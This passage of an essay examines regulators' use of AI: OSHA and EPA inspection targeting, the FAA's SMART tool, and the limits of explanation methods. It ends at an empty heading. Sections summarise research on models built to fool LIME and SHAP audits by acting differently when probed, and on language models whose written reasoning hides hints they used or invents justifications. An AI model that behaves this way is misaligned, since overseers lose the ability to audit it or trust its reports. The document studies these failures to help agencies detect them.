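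The EU's AI Act of 2024 may not help companies much. It classifies systems by their use, and its list of high-risk uses does not seem to include ordinary tools that rank factories or summarise licence applications. The list does include software that serves as a safety component in running road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, but that entry concerns regulated products, because it covers the operator's equipment. Other entries cover public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. An agency that investigates crimes might fall under the policing entry if it used a tool to evaluate the reliability of evidence. A person can claim the act's right to an explanation only when a decision relies on a listed high-risk system.

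A company therefore has to rely on general administrative law, which does protect organizations. The US Administrative Procedure Act defines a "person" to include corporations and associations, and in the Netherlands an environmental group won the AERIUS ruling on publication. But a company can hardly argue that a model distorted its case unless it knows that the regulator used one. The Dutch court addressed this by requiring the ministers to publish without waiting for a request. In the United States and Britain, a company may have to sue and hope that the tool appears in the agency's record.

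## When a recommendation becomes the decision

Agencies usually respond to concerns about their software by saying that it only advises and a person decides, as Jodi Baker did for the FAA. Karanicolas is less sure, writing that such tools have begun to complement officials' judgement and in some cases to supplant it. Whether a tool complements or supplants an official's judgement depends largely on what the official still sees.

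### Deciding, recommending, ranking and filtering

Software decides when its output takes legal effect without anyone considering the case, as when a computer awards a benefit under Britain's Social Security Act. It recommends when it proposes an outcome for a case that an official also examines. A software assistant might suggest approving a power uprate, and the reviewer could open the application and disagree. Software ranks when it puts cases in order and officials work down the list until their time or money runs out. It filters when it removes cases or material before an official sees them, as when a search tool returns ten passages from a 3,000-page application or a program closes incident reports as duplicates.

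A model that recommends a decision can fairly be described as only advising, provided the reviewer really does check the recommendation, which automation bias makes less certain. But when a model ranks sites for inspection and the budget covers only some of them, the ranking largely determines which sites the reviewer considers. Suppose an agency oversees 10,000 sites and can visit 500. The manager who approves the visits sees 500 names, and perhaps strikes out a few and adds others that worry her. She has not decided against visiting most of the other sites, because she never considered them.

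For site 7,312 there is no decision to review, so nobody has to give reasons or record a refusal. The owner does not want to complain about the lack of an inspection, and the workers do not know the site has a score.

Even before machine learning, officials never wrote down their reasons for skipping a workplace. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) reports that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the millions of workplaces they oversee. But under the older methods, the rule for choosing workplaces was often visible. In 2008, OSHA put a workplace on its main inspection list if, per 100 full-time workers, it had reported at least 11 injuries that led to time off, restricted work or a transfer, or at least nine that led to time off. A union could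 check an employer's injury log against that rule and argue that the threshold was too high, but it could do neither with an unpublished score from a learned model.

When a tool ranks inspection targets, the decisions someone can answer for are what the model should predict and how far down the list inspectors should go. An agency that wants to remain accountable for its inspections should have a named official sign off on both.

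### What better targeting achieves

The case for letting software rank sites is strong, and some of the best evidence comes from OSHA's own random selection of workplaces to inspect. From 1999 to 2014, the agency's Site-Specific Targeting programme used a yearly survey of 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces with at least 40 employees in hazardous industries. About 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates went on a primary list, and roughly 7,000 with the next-highest rates went on a secondary one. Many local offices could not visit every workplace on a list, so OSHA's software randomly picked which ones to visit.

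*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used this lottery as an experiment. Its sample had 6,977 cases in which the software assigned a listed workplace to inspection and 9,164 in which it did not. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%.

The true effect may be smaller than 9%. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, reports a more cautious result in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. In the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance, injuries fell by 3% at the workplaces picked by lottery, or 4% at those actually inspected, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The 9% seems to depend partly on a later adjustment for workplaces that were not picked in one year but were inspected in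 another.

The researchers then estimated how many injuries OSHA could have averted with the same number of visits if it had chosen workplaces differently. *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, quotes the results. Inspecting the workplaces with the most injuries over the previous four years would have averted 1.9 times as many injuries as the actual programme did. Machine learning would have raised this to 2.1 times if used to pick the workplaces with the most predicted injuries, and to 2.2 times if used to pick those where a visit would probably prevent the most.

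As the blog points out, the simple rule does nearly as well as the models, and a regulator can explain it. It captures three-quarters of the possible gain. But the researchers estimate the whole gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade, so an agency that chose the simple rule for its clarity might be accepting about 4,000 more injuries.

Choosing between the two models is also a policy decision. Inspectors who follow a model that predicts injuries go to the most dangerous workplaces. If the model instead predicts the effect of a visit, they may skip a dangerous workplace whose managers would ignore them and visit a safer one whose managers would act. The totals are almost the same, but different workers benefit. A data scientist could make this decision, without the workers at either place ever knowing, by choosing which quantity the model predicts.

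All these figures come from past data, since OSHA did not try out the new rules. Hindsight does not seem to explain the gains. In an online appendix, Johnson and colleagues found similar benefits when they trained their models only on the 2001 to 2006 lists and applied them to the 2007 to 2010 lists. But the study covers only workplaces already on OSHA's lists, so it cannot show what inspectors would have found elsewhere.

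A study of water pollution by Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks covered every facility but had a weaker design. Regulators oversee more than 300,000 facilities under the US Clean Water Act and inspect fewer than 10% of them in a given year, according to Stanford News' *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring* (2018). The researchers fitted models to past inspections, estimated how likely each facility was to fail one, and reassigned the inspections on paper in four scenarios. With the fewest constraints, they predicted that inspectors would find up to seven times as many violations. When they guaranteed every facility some chance of a visit and kept to each state's budget, they predicted about twice as many. Nobody inspected the facilities on the new lists, so many of the extra violations were the models' own predictions, and the gains are only as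 reliable as those predictions.

Inspectors tested the EPA's hazardous-waste model in the field, but its reported 47% improvement was probably a forecast from old records. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?*, by the researchers who built the model with the agency, forecasts a 46% rise in the share of inspections that uncover a severe violation. The researchers had records for only about 2% of sites, so they could not tell whether the forecast would hold for the rest. Regulators "remained unconvinced", according to the E&E Lab, the University of Chicago group behind the project. The lab then proposed testing the model against the agency.

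The EPA and the model each chose half of the facilities to inspect, according to a notice on Bay Area Science for a talk by Katherine Meckel of the University of California San Diego. In preliminary results from University of Chicago slides (2019), inspectors found severe violations at 22% of the sites the EPA chose and 40% of those the model chose. The researchers now put the gain at 79% in their summary. The lab puts it at 82% and says the EPA decided to use the model nationwide.

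This is the most persuasive result in favour of ranking by machine, even though it comes from the people who built the model, because inspectors checked the predictions on site and the test compared the model's choices with the EPA's own. However, the test covered only sites that the EPA or the model had picked for inspection, so it cannot show how many severe violations there were elsewhere. It also doesn't show how far inspectors follow a model that they are free to ignore. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* describes a proposed randomized trial that would address this second question by giving Clean Air Act inspectors access to a model's predictions in stages.

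England's Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates hospitals and social care, had less success. It used a statistical tool called Intelligent Monitoring to score hospital trusts for the risk of poor care. Griffiths and colleagues (2016) compared these scores with the ratings that large teams of inspectors later gave the same trusts. According to King's College London's summary of the findings for REF 2021, a national assessment of university research, the scores could not predict the ratings, separate good trusts from poor ones, or even identify the worst.

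The CQC's tool used conventional statistics, so this is not evidence against machine learning in particular. Inspectors' ratings are also an imperfect measure of care, so the tool's scores may have been better than they looked. Even then, the CQC would have had no evidence that the scores were worth following.

The CQC has since changed its methods. *Risk Categorisation*, its entry in the British government's register of algorithmic tools, describes four risk models, for adult social care, general practice, independent healthcare, and urgent and emergency care. For other services, the CQC uses rules that draw on their ratings. The risk categories are medium, high and very high, and the CQC updates about 46,000 scores a month. Researchers could repeat the earlier comparison on the new scores, but only if inspectors still visit enough services in the medium category, which is now the lowest.

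### What an agency cannot learn from its own inspections

An agency usually learns whether a site is dangerous only by inspecting it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A label is the known outcome that a model learns from, and an uninspected site has no label, which is different from having a clean record.

OSHA partly avoids this problem because employers report injuries whether or not an inspector comes, but it then depends on their honesty. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that targeting by injury rate sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully, and misses firms that report inaccurately or whose hazards have not yet caused grave harm. Each year, OSHA added to its lists some workplaces that had not answered the survey or had reported very low rates, to check their data.

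Selective labels can hide how many hazards a model misses. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 sites have a serious hazard, and inspectors find 120 of them by visiting the 500 sites with the highest scores. The model does very well by the usual measure, because 24% of visits find a hazard, compared with 2% if visits were random. But 80 hazards remain among the other 9,500 sites. The agency knows only that it found 120 hazards in 500 visits, which would be equally true if eight or 800 remained.

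Retraining the model on these results can make the gap permanent. Suppose 40 of the 80 remaining hazards are at small warehouses that store batteries, which inspectors have rarely visited. The model gave these warehouses low scores, so none was among the 500, and this year's results contain no warehouses. If the agency's engineers leave unvisited sites out of the new training data, the model learns nothing about warehouses, and if they count unvisited sites as clean, it learns that warehouses are safe. Either way, the warehouses will probably be left off next year's list too. Meanwhile, inspectors find new violations every year at the chemical plants near the top of the list, which keeps the scores of similar plants high. This is a feedback loop, because the model's outputs determine which data its later versions learn from. The share of visits that find a hazard may even rise while the number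 of undiscovered hazards grows.

Companies can make the loop worse. According to Stanford News, Hino and her colleagues warned that a facility might manipulate the data it reports, or relax its standards if it knows a visit is unlikely. A type of site that was safe when the agency trained the model could become dangerous because inspectors stopped coming.

Real inspection programmes leave large gaps. According to E&E News' *Watchdog*, the EPA's inspector general found that the agency and the states had inspected 5,499 of the 6,827 large generators of hazardous waste between 2020 and 2024. Inspectors found violations, many of them presumably minor, at 4,661 of those sites. The other 1,328 generators had no inspection in those five years. If they broke the rules at only half the rate of the inspected sites, more than 500 had violations that no one recorded.

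### What random inspection costs

The remedy is for inspectors to visit some sites at random, whatever their scores. Hino and her colleagues recommended this together with occasional retraining. The random visits supply labels for retraining from types of site that inspectors would never visit if they followed the model alone.

A small random sample can mislead, however. In the example, 80 of the 9,500 unvisited sites have a serious hazard, or about 0.84%. The chance that a number of random visits all find nothing is roughly:

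- for 50 visits, (1 − 80/9,500)^50, or about 66%
- for 300 visits, (1 − 80/9,500)^300, or about 8%

An agency that made 50 extra visits would therefore probably find nothing, and might wrongly announce that its model had missed nothing. Even if 550 of the 9,500 sites were hazardous, 50 random visits would find none about 5% of the time. If 300 visits found nothing, the same reasoning would give a ceiling of about 95 hazardous sites. On average, 300 visits would find two or three of the 80 hazards, enough to show that the model misses some but not to estimate precisely how many.

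An inspection under OSHA's programme cost the agency about $3,400, according to Arnold Ventures, so 50 extra random visits would cost $170,000 and 300 would cost about $1 million at the prices of the time. Missed hazards are a bigger problem than money when the budget is fixed, because each random visit then replaces one to a site with a high score. Suppose that 10% of the 300 lowest-ranked sites on the list of 500 have hazards. If the agency replaced those visits with random ones, it would miss 30 hazards and find only three or four others. Workers at the sites that lost their inspections would bear the risk so that the agency could learn about its model.

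This is a serious objection to a large programme of random visits, but a weak reason to have none. An agency can spread the visits over several years if conditions change slowly, or draw more of them from types of site it has rarely inspected and correct for the oversampling when it estimates the total. Random visits also deter companies that would otherwise know they would not be inspected. OSHA's lottery cost even less, because every workplace in it had a high injury rate and was worth visiting anyway. It gave the agency unusually good evidence on whether its inspections prevent injuries, but none about workplaces that were not in the lottery. The agency can learn about those only by visiting some of them.

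### The dispute over the FAA's SMART

The FAA both regulates aviation and runs American air traffic control. Its newest planning software is used for air traffic control and has no role in licensing. The agency describes the software as a tool that makes recommendations. Members of Congress have spent the autumn of 2026 asking whether that description is accurate and who would be accountable for a bad recommendation.

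Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion and suggest changes to routes and schedules. The FAA began using it around Washington's three main airports on 21 September 2026. Air Space Intelligence, a small company, developed SMART and has a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million for it and a related system. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that the tool is meant to cut delays and cancellations rather than improve safety. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, makes that distinction less clear, because it states that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart and that SMART "helps them do that".

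The FAA and the developer have consistently said that people make the decisions. Phillip Buckendorf, the developer's chief executive, said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that "the machine never makes a decision" and that the human traffic manager is the judge. In the procedure described in AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and forward recommendations to the agency's national command centre in Virginia. The command centre sends them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to carry them out. At least three groups can therefore stop a bad recommendation, but each might assume that another has checked it.

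The major airlines' trade association praised the project. According to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), the controllers' union did not oppose it outright, but said it could not judge the effect on its members because it had taken no part in the design, testing or implementation. Dave Riley, a retired controller whom WWNO interviewed, expected little danger from the software because controllers would still keep aircraft apart, but he doubted it would do much about the shortage of controllers.

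According to AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*, more than two dozen House members asked the FAA on 9 October to suspend SMART. They wanted to see its safety evaluations and the standards it would have to meet before wider use, and asked who would be responsible if one of its recommendations contributed to an incident. A few days later, 23 House Democrats asked Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, to investigate. In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*, they warned that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". That worry fits a language model better than a forecasting tool, although SMART's inputs include air traffic control communications. Their request for measurable standards of safety and reliability is more convincing.

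On 10 November, day 50 of a planned 90-day validation period, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 centres that handle high-altitude and long-distance traffic. The agency reported that SMART had by then helped to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. These figures cover only suggestions that people accepted, and the savings are relative to routes that the aircraft did not fly. To judge whether managers really make the decisions, an outsider would also need to know how many suggestions they rejected and why.

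Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure stopped flights across the country for nearly five hours. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor because the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Nothing public contradicts this, but 24 House Democrats cited the failure in a letter of 24 November, when they asked which data the FAA had used to validate the tool and what would happen if SMART itself failed. They also raised reports of retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reports that the FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers. It also notes that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had called the tool essentially "dumb AI".

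The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, defended the expansion before a House subcommittee on 1 December. According to MeriTalk, he said that aviation companies had asked to test SMART on routes outside the capital, and that the FAA was validating it with airlines to help them find better routes for the flight plans they submit. He cited a storm that had moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners route flights around it. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the full committee, replied that aviation unions would be saying so if SMART really left controllers' work unchanged, and he was hearing the opposite.

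Bedford's account complicates the question of who decides. If an airline changes its flight plan because of SMART, the plan reaches the FAA with the recommendation already in it, and the local manager has no separate recommendation to accept or reject. The airline is formally free to ignore the advice. But Bedford had told a Senate hearing earlier in the year that the FAA needed to manage traffic itself rather than let airlines "schedule however they want", so an airline might reasonably treat a suggestion from the agency's software as more than advice.

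The FAA has a good answer to the fear that the software will cause collisions, since controllers still use other systems to keep aircraft apart. It has not answered as well whether SMART was ready for national use. At the hearing, Representative Hank Johnson pressed Bedford for the benchmarks that would show this. Bedford named none, but said that a safety officer works with the project and that SMART is separate from controllers' systems. The original 90 days end around 20 December, and unless the FAA publishes the standards it set, nobody outside the agency will be able to tell whether SMART met them.

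## Whether an official can know why a model reached its conclusion

Suppose a regulator's tool estimates a 60% chance that inspectors would find a serious hazard at a chemical plant, and an official then refuses to renew the plant's licence. The owner asks why. An engineer at the agency could describe the model in general terms, as several hundred decision trees fitted to ten years of inspection records. A data scientist could say which details of this plant raised the estimate. An inspector could describe the evidence that supports the conclusion, such as a relief valve rusted shut. The official could say that he refused because the rules require a working relief valve, this plant has none, and the owner ignored two warnings.

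People call all four answers explanations, but one can be true while another is false or missing. The valve may be rusted shut even though the model has no data on valves. The data scientist may correctly report that the plant's age raised the score, even though age has nothing to do with the refusal.

### Which of these accountability requires

The CAA says in its AI principles that it must understand how AI works within a system and "why it makes specific decisions". A description of the model would meet the first demand, but the second requires an explanation of each output, which current methods may not be able to provide. In New Zealand, the Ministry for Regulation's *Opportunities and risks* treats it as a warning sign if regulators cannot explain how an AI output informed a decision, or why they accepted or rejected the output. An agency can meet that standard with any model if its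 staff record what they did with the output.

Accountability always requires the official to give reasons. If the decision goes against a particular company, it also requires evidence about that company, because otherwise the reasons contain no facts the company could dispute. Whoever chose the tool needs the general account of it to defend the choice.

An explanation of the individual output is useful but not essential. The official who refused the licence because of the valve can defend the refusal without knowing why the score was 60%. He would need the explanation only if he had only the score to rely on, and the explanation would then have to be reliable enough to replace a finding about the plant.

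### Models simple enough to read

One way to know reliably why a model reached its conclusion is to use a model that people can read without a separate explanation, such as a short list of rules. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that agencies should use such models. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant, but Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, is equally accurate.

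Rudin also objects to explaining a complex model with a simpler one. If the simple model matched the complex one perfectly, nobody would need the complex one. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which those are. Even a close match can mislead. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. She thinks that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

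Two of her practical points apply to inspectors. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this, so they cannot tell how far to adjust the score. An inspector who hears that a plant has just lost its safety manager has the same problem with an opaque score, because she doesn't know whether it already reflects the loss. Longer forms also lead to more typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130).

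The dispute is over whether readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth when the data come in meaningful columns. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and reading the models helped her team find errors in the data. More recent evidence is less favourable to readable models. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five kinds of model on 24 public datasets. Logistic regression, a readable weighted sum, was right 79.2% of the time on average, compared with 81.8% to 82.7% for the four kinds built from many decision trees. He used default settings, whereas Rudin has in mind models that experts refine over several rounds, so the gap may shrink with effort.

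A small gap can still matter, as it did between the simple rule and the models for choosing OSHA's inspections. Rudin's advice is strongest for scores that count against someone, because the affected party then has the most need to read the model. It does not help with searching a 3,000-page application, because nobody has a readable model that can do this.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

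For models too complex to read, data scientists usually use feature attribution, which divides an output among the inputs. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most. The weights in that sum are the explanation. SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the output.

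Take a model that uses two facts about a plant. It gives a risk of 10% to a plant with neither problem, 30% if maintenance is overdue, 20% if there has been a prior incident, and 60% if both are true. For a plant with both problems, there are two possible orders:

- If maintenance comes first, it adds 20 points (from 10% to 30%), and the incident then adds 30 (from 30% to 60%).
- If the incident comes first, it adds 10 points (from 10% to 20%), and maintenance then adds 40 (from 20% to 60%).

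Overdue maintenance therefore gets (20 + 40)/2 = 30 points and the prior incident gets (30 + 10)/2 = 20. Together they make up the 50 points between the baseline of 10% and the plant's score of 60%.

The arithmetic is exact, but an inspector would also want to know that the model treats overdue maintenance as much worse at a plant that has already had an incident, and "30 and 20" doesn't show this. Separately, the two problems add only 20 and 10 points. The model adds the other 20 points because the problems occur together, and the method splits these equally between them.

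The result also depends on which plants the data scientist chooses for comparison. If all of them have had an incident, the baseline is 20%. Maintenance then gets all 40 points and the incident gets none, although neither the plant nor the model has changed.

More importantly, these numbers describe the model, not the cause of the hazard. Suppose the plant lost half its technicians last year, which delayed maintenance and led to the incident. The model has no data on staffing, so its explanation cannot include this cause. If the owner hires contractors for a week to clear the backlog, the score drops to 20%, but the plant is still as short of technicians.

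Adding staffing data might not solve this. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that the usual calculation can represent only direct effects and ignores root causes that work through other inputs. If staffing affects the score only through maintenance, the calculation attributes none of the score to staffing. The paper proposes a version that accounts for real-world causes, but someone has to supply knowledge of those causes. At a safety regulator, this would be an engineer who has studied plants of this type, and her analysis would be better evidence than the attribution.

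### Asking what would have changed the score

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have changed the output. If the agency flags every plant that scores above 50%, the owner of a flagged plant could learn that up-to-date maintenance would have lowered its score to 20%. She can act on this, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the altered case.

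The score would fall by 40 points, not the 30 that the Shapley calculation attributed to maintenance, so an attribution does not predict what a repair would achieve. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general version of this for methods whose attributions, like SHAP's, add up to the difference from the baseline. For models as flexible as neural networks, and without further assumptions, a user of such a method may do no better than random guessing when predicting whether raising an input would raise or lower the output.

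Suppose a model scores plants only by the number of days since their last maintenance. The average score is 10%, and this plant also scores 10%. The attribution to maintenance is zero because the plant's score does not differ from the average. But the score might rise to 40% if maintenance were delayed by another week, so an official would be wrong to conclude from the zero that maintenance does not matter here.

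The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions work well for simple linear models. But Bilodeau and his colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. This is good advice for a regulator, and following it takes little effort. If a company claims that an old incident led to the rejection of its application, staff can remove the incident from the input and run the model again.

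Counterfactuals have limits too. Without the prior incident, the plant in the example would have scored 30% and would not have been flagged, but the owner cannot undo an incident. A counterfactual also shows her how to avoid a flag, which may not make the plant safer, since she might only change what she enters in the maintenance log.

### How far attributions can be trusted

A dishonest vendor can make attributions show almost anything. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagined a company that must let regulators query its model but wants to hide the model's bias. LIME and SHAP both feed the model altered cases, many of which look unlike any real person or plant. The researchers trained a detector to recognize these artificial cases, so that their model could apply a biased rule to real cases and a harmless rule to artificial ones.

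The researchers tested this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 loan applicants. The biased rules used only sex for the loan applicants and only race for the other two datasets. When the target was LIME, a harmless input ranked first in every explanation for the defendants and communities, and in 91% of those for the loan applicants. SHAP was harder to fool. One decoy input displaced the sensitive one from first place in 84% to 100% of cases, but two decoys did so in only 67% and 71% of cases on the two datasets where they were tried. The disguise also had a drawback, because the models built to fool SHAP matched the biased rule on only 75% to 91% of real cases.

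Seven years later, the standard methods are still vulnerable. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) describes ten experiments with similar trick models for credit scoring and criminal justice. In nine of them, LIME and SHAP ranked the sensitive input first in no more than 5% of explanations. In the tenth they did better, but still ranked the decoy first more often than the sensitive input. The paper proposes a method that resisted these attacks. However, a review, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes a proof that any method meeting certain natural conditions will fail to tell a fair model from an unfair one in some cases. The review adds that checking models through explanations can still be useful in practice.

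An agency has little reason to fear this trick in a model it builds itself, but it should be wary of a model it buys or licenses as part of a product. It can ask for the model itself instead of query access. It can also compare the model's outputs for pairs of real plants that differ mainly in the suspect input. Because the plants are real, a detector for artificial cases should not flag them.

Ordinary data preparation can distort attributions even if everyone is honest. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that sorting ages into bands can make age look less important to a model. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested this on a fixed classifier, setting up the comparison in six ways. Among cases where the predicted class stayed the same, SHAP's figure for age changed greatly in 45% to 94%, depending on the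 set-up. But the ranking of inputs hardly changed, and the top three stayed the same. If this holds more widely, an official could put some trust in which inputs an explanation ranks highest, but little in the number of points beside each one.

The ranking may still depend on the explanation method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced rankings that ran in opposite directions. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

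*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that some of this disagreement is to be expected, because many of the methods compute different quantities. On this view, a conflict is informative only if both methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and alter the inputs in the same way. An agency should therefore check these settings before drawing conclusions from a conflict. But an official or a company that receives only one chart cannot see that another reasonable choice of settings would have produced a different one. In a credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs but ordered them differently, and the input LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP's ranking.

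Choosing a different model can change an explanation as much as choosing a different explanation method. Thackshanaramana made 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models that had made the same prediction. In 35.4% of them, the SHAP rankings had little in common (a rank correlation below 0.5), and in 76.8% at least one of the top three inputs differed. For some defendants whom both models rated high-risk, one model relied most on prior convictions and the other on age, so the explanations differed even though each correctly described its own model.

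*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this whenever inputs are strongly correlated. If overdue maintenance and staff shortages usually occur together, one good model may rely on maintenance and another on staffing. No single ranking that puts one input above the other can then be faithful to both models. So if an owner learns that maintenance was the main factor in her score, that may be partly because the agency happened to choose one of two equally good models.

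### Citations and stated reasoning from language models

Large language models can also supply citations and written accounts of how they reached an answer, both of which resemble explanations. A citation points to evidence but does not show what produced the answer, and for most purposes it does not need to.

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes hazard scenarios for a given outcome, such as damage to an airliner on its final approach. It links each scenario to the most similar reports in a NASA collection of real incidents. An analyst can read these reports to see that something similar has happened and judge the scenario for herself. The links do not show where the scenario came from, because the reports come from a set the researchers had held back for testing.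 Each scenario also has a "plausibility" score, which reflects whether combinations of its factors have ever occurred with the same outcome, not how often, so reading it as a probability would be misleading.

If a reviewer at the NRC finds that a cited page supports the summary, she has evidence she can defend, whatever happened inside the model. She still has to judge the page itself. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested whether language models trust a source less when its statistics are impossible. For each model, the measure of trust changed by no more than 0.03, whether or not the model reasoned at length first. A summary might therefore rely on a test report whose figures cannot be right. Checking citations also won't reveal a relevant passage that the model left out.

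A model's account of its own reasoning looks more like an explanation than a citation does, but it is less dependable. Many recent language models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps before the answer. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its researchers added hints about the answers, some of them wrong, to test questions and checked whether a model that used a hint mentioned it in its reasoning. According to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a summary of the study, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%.

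Both models are now well out of date, and later results vary widely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models with openly available parameters, using 498 multiple-choice questions and 41,832 runs. When a hint had changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. The model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. The rate also depends on the method of measurement, since three ways of classifying the same answers gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

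Young searched for keywords showing that the models had acknowledged the hints. About 87.5% of the acknowledgements he looked for appeared in the preliminary reasoning but only about 28.6% in the final answer, so someone who reads only the answer would miss most of them. An agency that buys such a tool should ask whether its staff can see the reasoning and keep it.

Hints also occur in a regulator's everyday work. A licence application can act as a hint because it argues that the plant is safe, and a reviewer may add another by asking the tool to "confirm" that a pump meets the standard. In Young's test, when hints about what the user believed changed the models' answers, the models acknowledged those hints in only 53.9% of cases.

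The design of the tests offers some reassurance. The Anthropic summary notes that the models did not need to reason in writing to answer the questions, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research that finds chains of thought more faithful when the model needs them to do the task. A ten-step calculation of pressure margins would probably be such a task, but judging whether a paragraph meets the intent of a rule might not be. However, the same paper also cites evidence that models can keep producing reasoning long after settling on an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers traced the internal computation of a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that it had made up a plausible argument for an answer it had been given, which nobody could have seen from the text.

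*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful chain of thought. The written steps must be enough to determine the answer, and the model must use them. A convincing argument can meet the first condition even if the model went straight from the question to the answer. Researchers test the second condition by altering the steps. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes earlier experiments that inserted mistakes into the reasoning or replaced it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the reasoning.

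A reviewer can use a simpler test, which *Position* (2026) sets out formally. She changes the factor that the reasoning treats as decisive and sees whether the answer changes too. For example, if the stated reason for doubting an application is a missing pump test, she can add a satisfactory test result and run the question again. If the doubts remain, something else produced them. If they disappear, that does not prove the reasoning is faithful, since other factors may also have contributed. It would be safest to treat the stated reasoning like any other text the model drafts and check each step.

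### One version and one input

Any of these explanations can become outdated when the model is updated. Suppose the vendor of the two-input model retrains it in March. The new version still scores the plant at 60% and a problem-free plant at 10%, but it gives 15% for overdue maintenance alone and 45% for a prior incident alone. The same arithmetic as before now gives maintenance 10 points and the incident 40. The data scientist would have told the owner in February that maintenance was the main factor and in April that the incident was, but monitoring the scores alone would not have revealed the change.

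This can also happen without any change in the data. Thackshanaramana compared pairs of neural networks on cases where both made the same prediction, and in 34.4% of comparisons their SHAP rankings had little in common. He attributes this to chance in how training starts and proceeds. The rate was 10% for pairs of tree-based models and 6.7% for pairs of linear ones, which is another reason to prefer simpler models where a regulator expects to retrain often.

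An explanation applies only to one version of a model and one input. If an owner appeals in April against a decision made in February, the agency has to reproduce the February output, using the February version and the plant's data as they stood then. If the explanation came from LIME or some forms of SHAP, the agency also needs the random settings, because two runs on the same case can differ. Patel found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeated runs than SHAP.

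A language model's answer is even harder to reconstruct, because the same question can produce different text on the same day. The agency should keep the original answer along with the prompt and the documents the tool retrieved. If a system learns continuously, the version used for an earlier decision may be lost unless someone saved a copy, so the agency has to keep version records before anyone complains.

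### Whether tested performance can replace explanation

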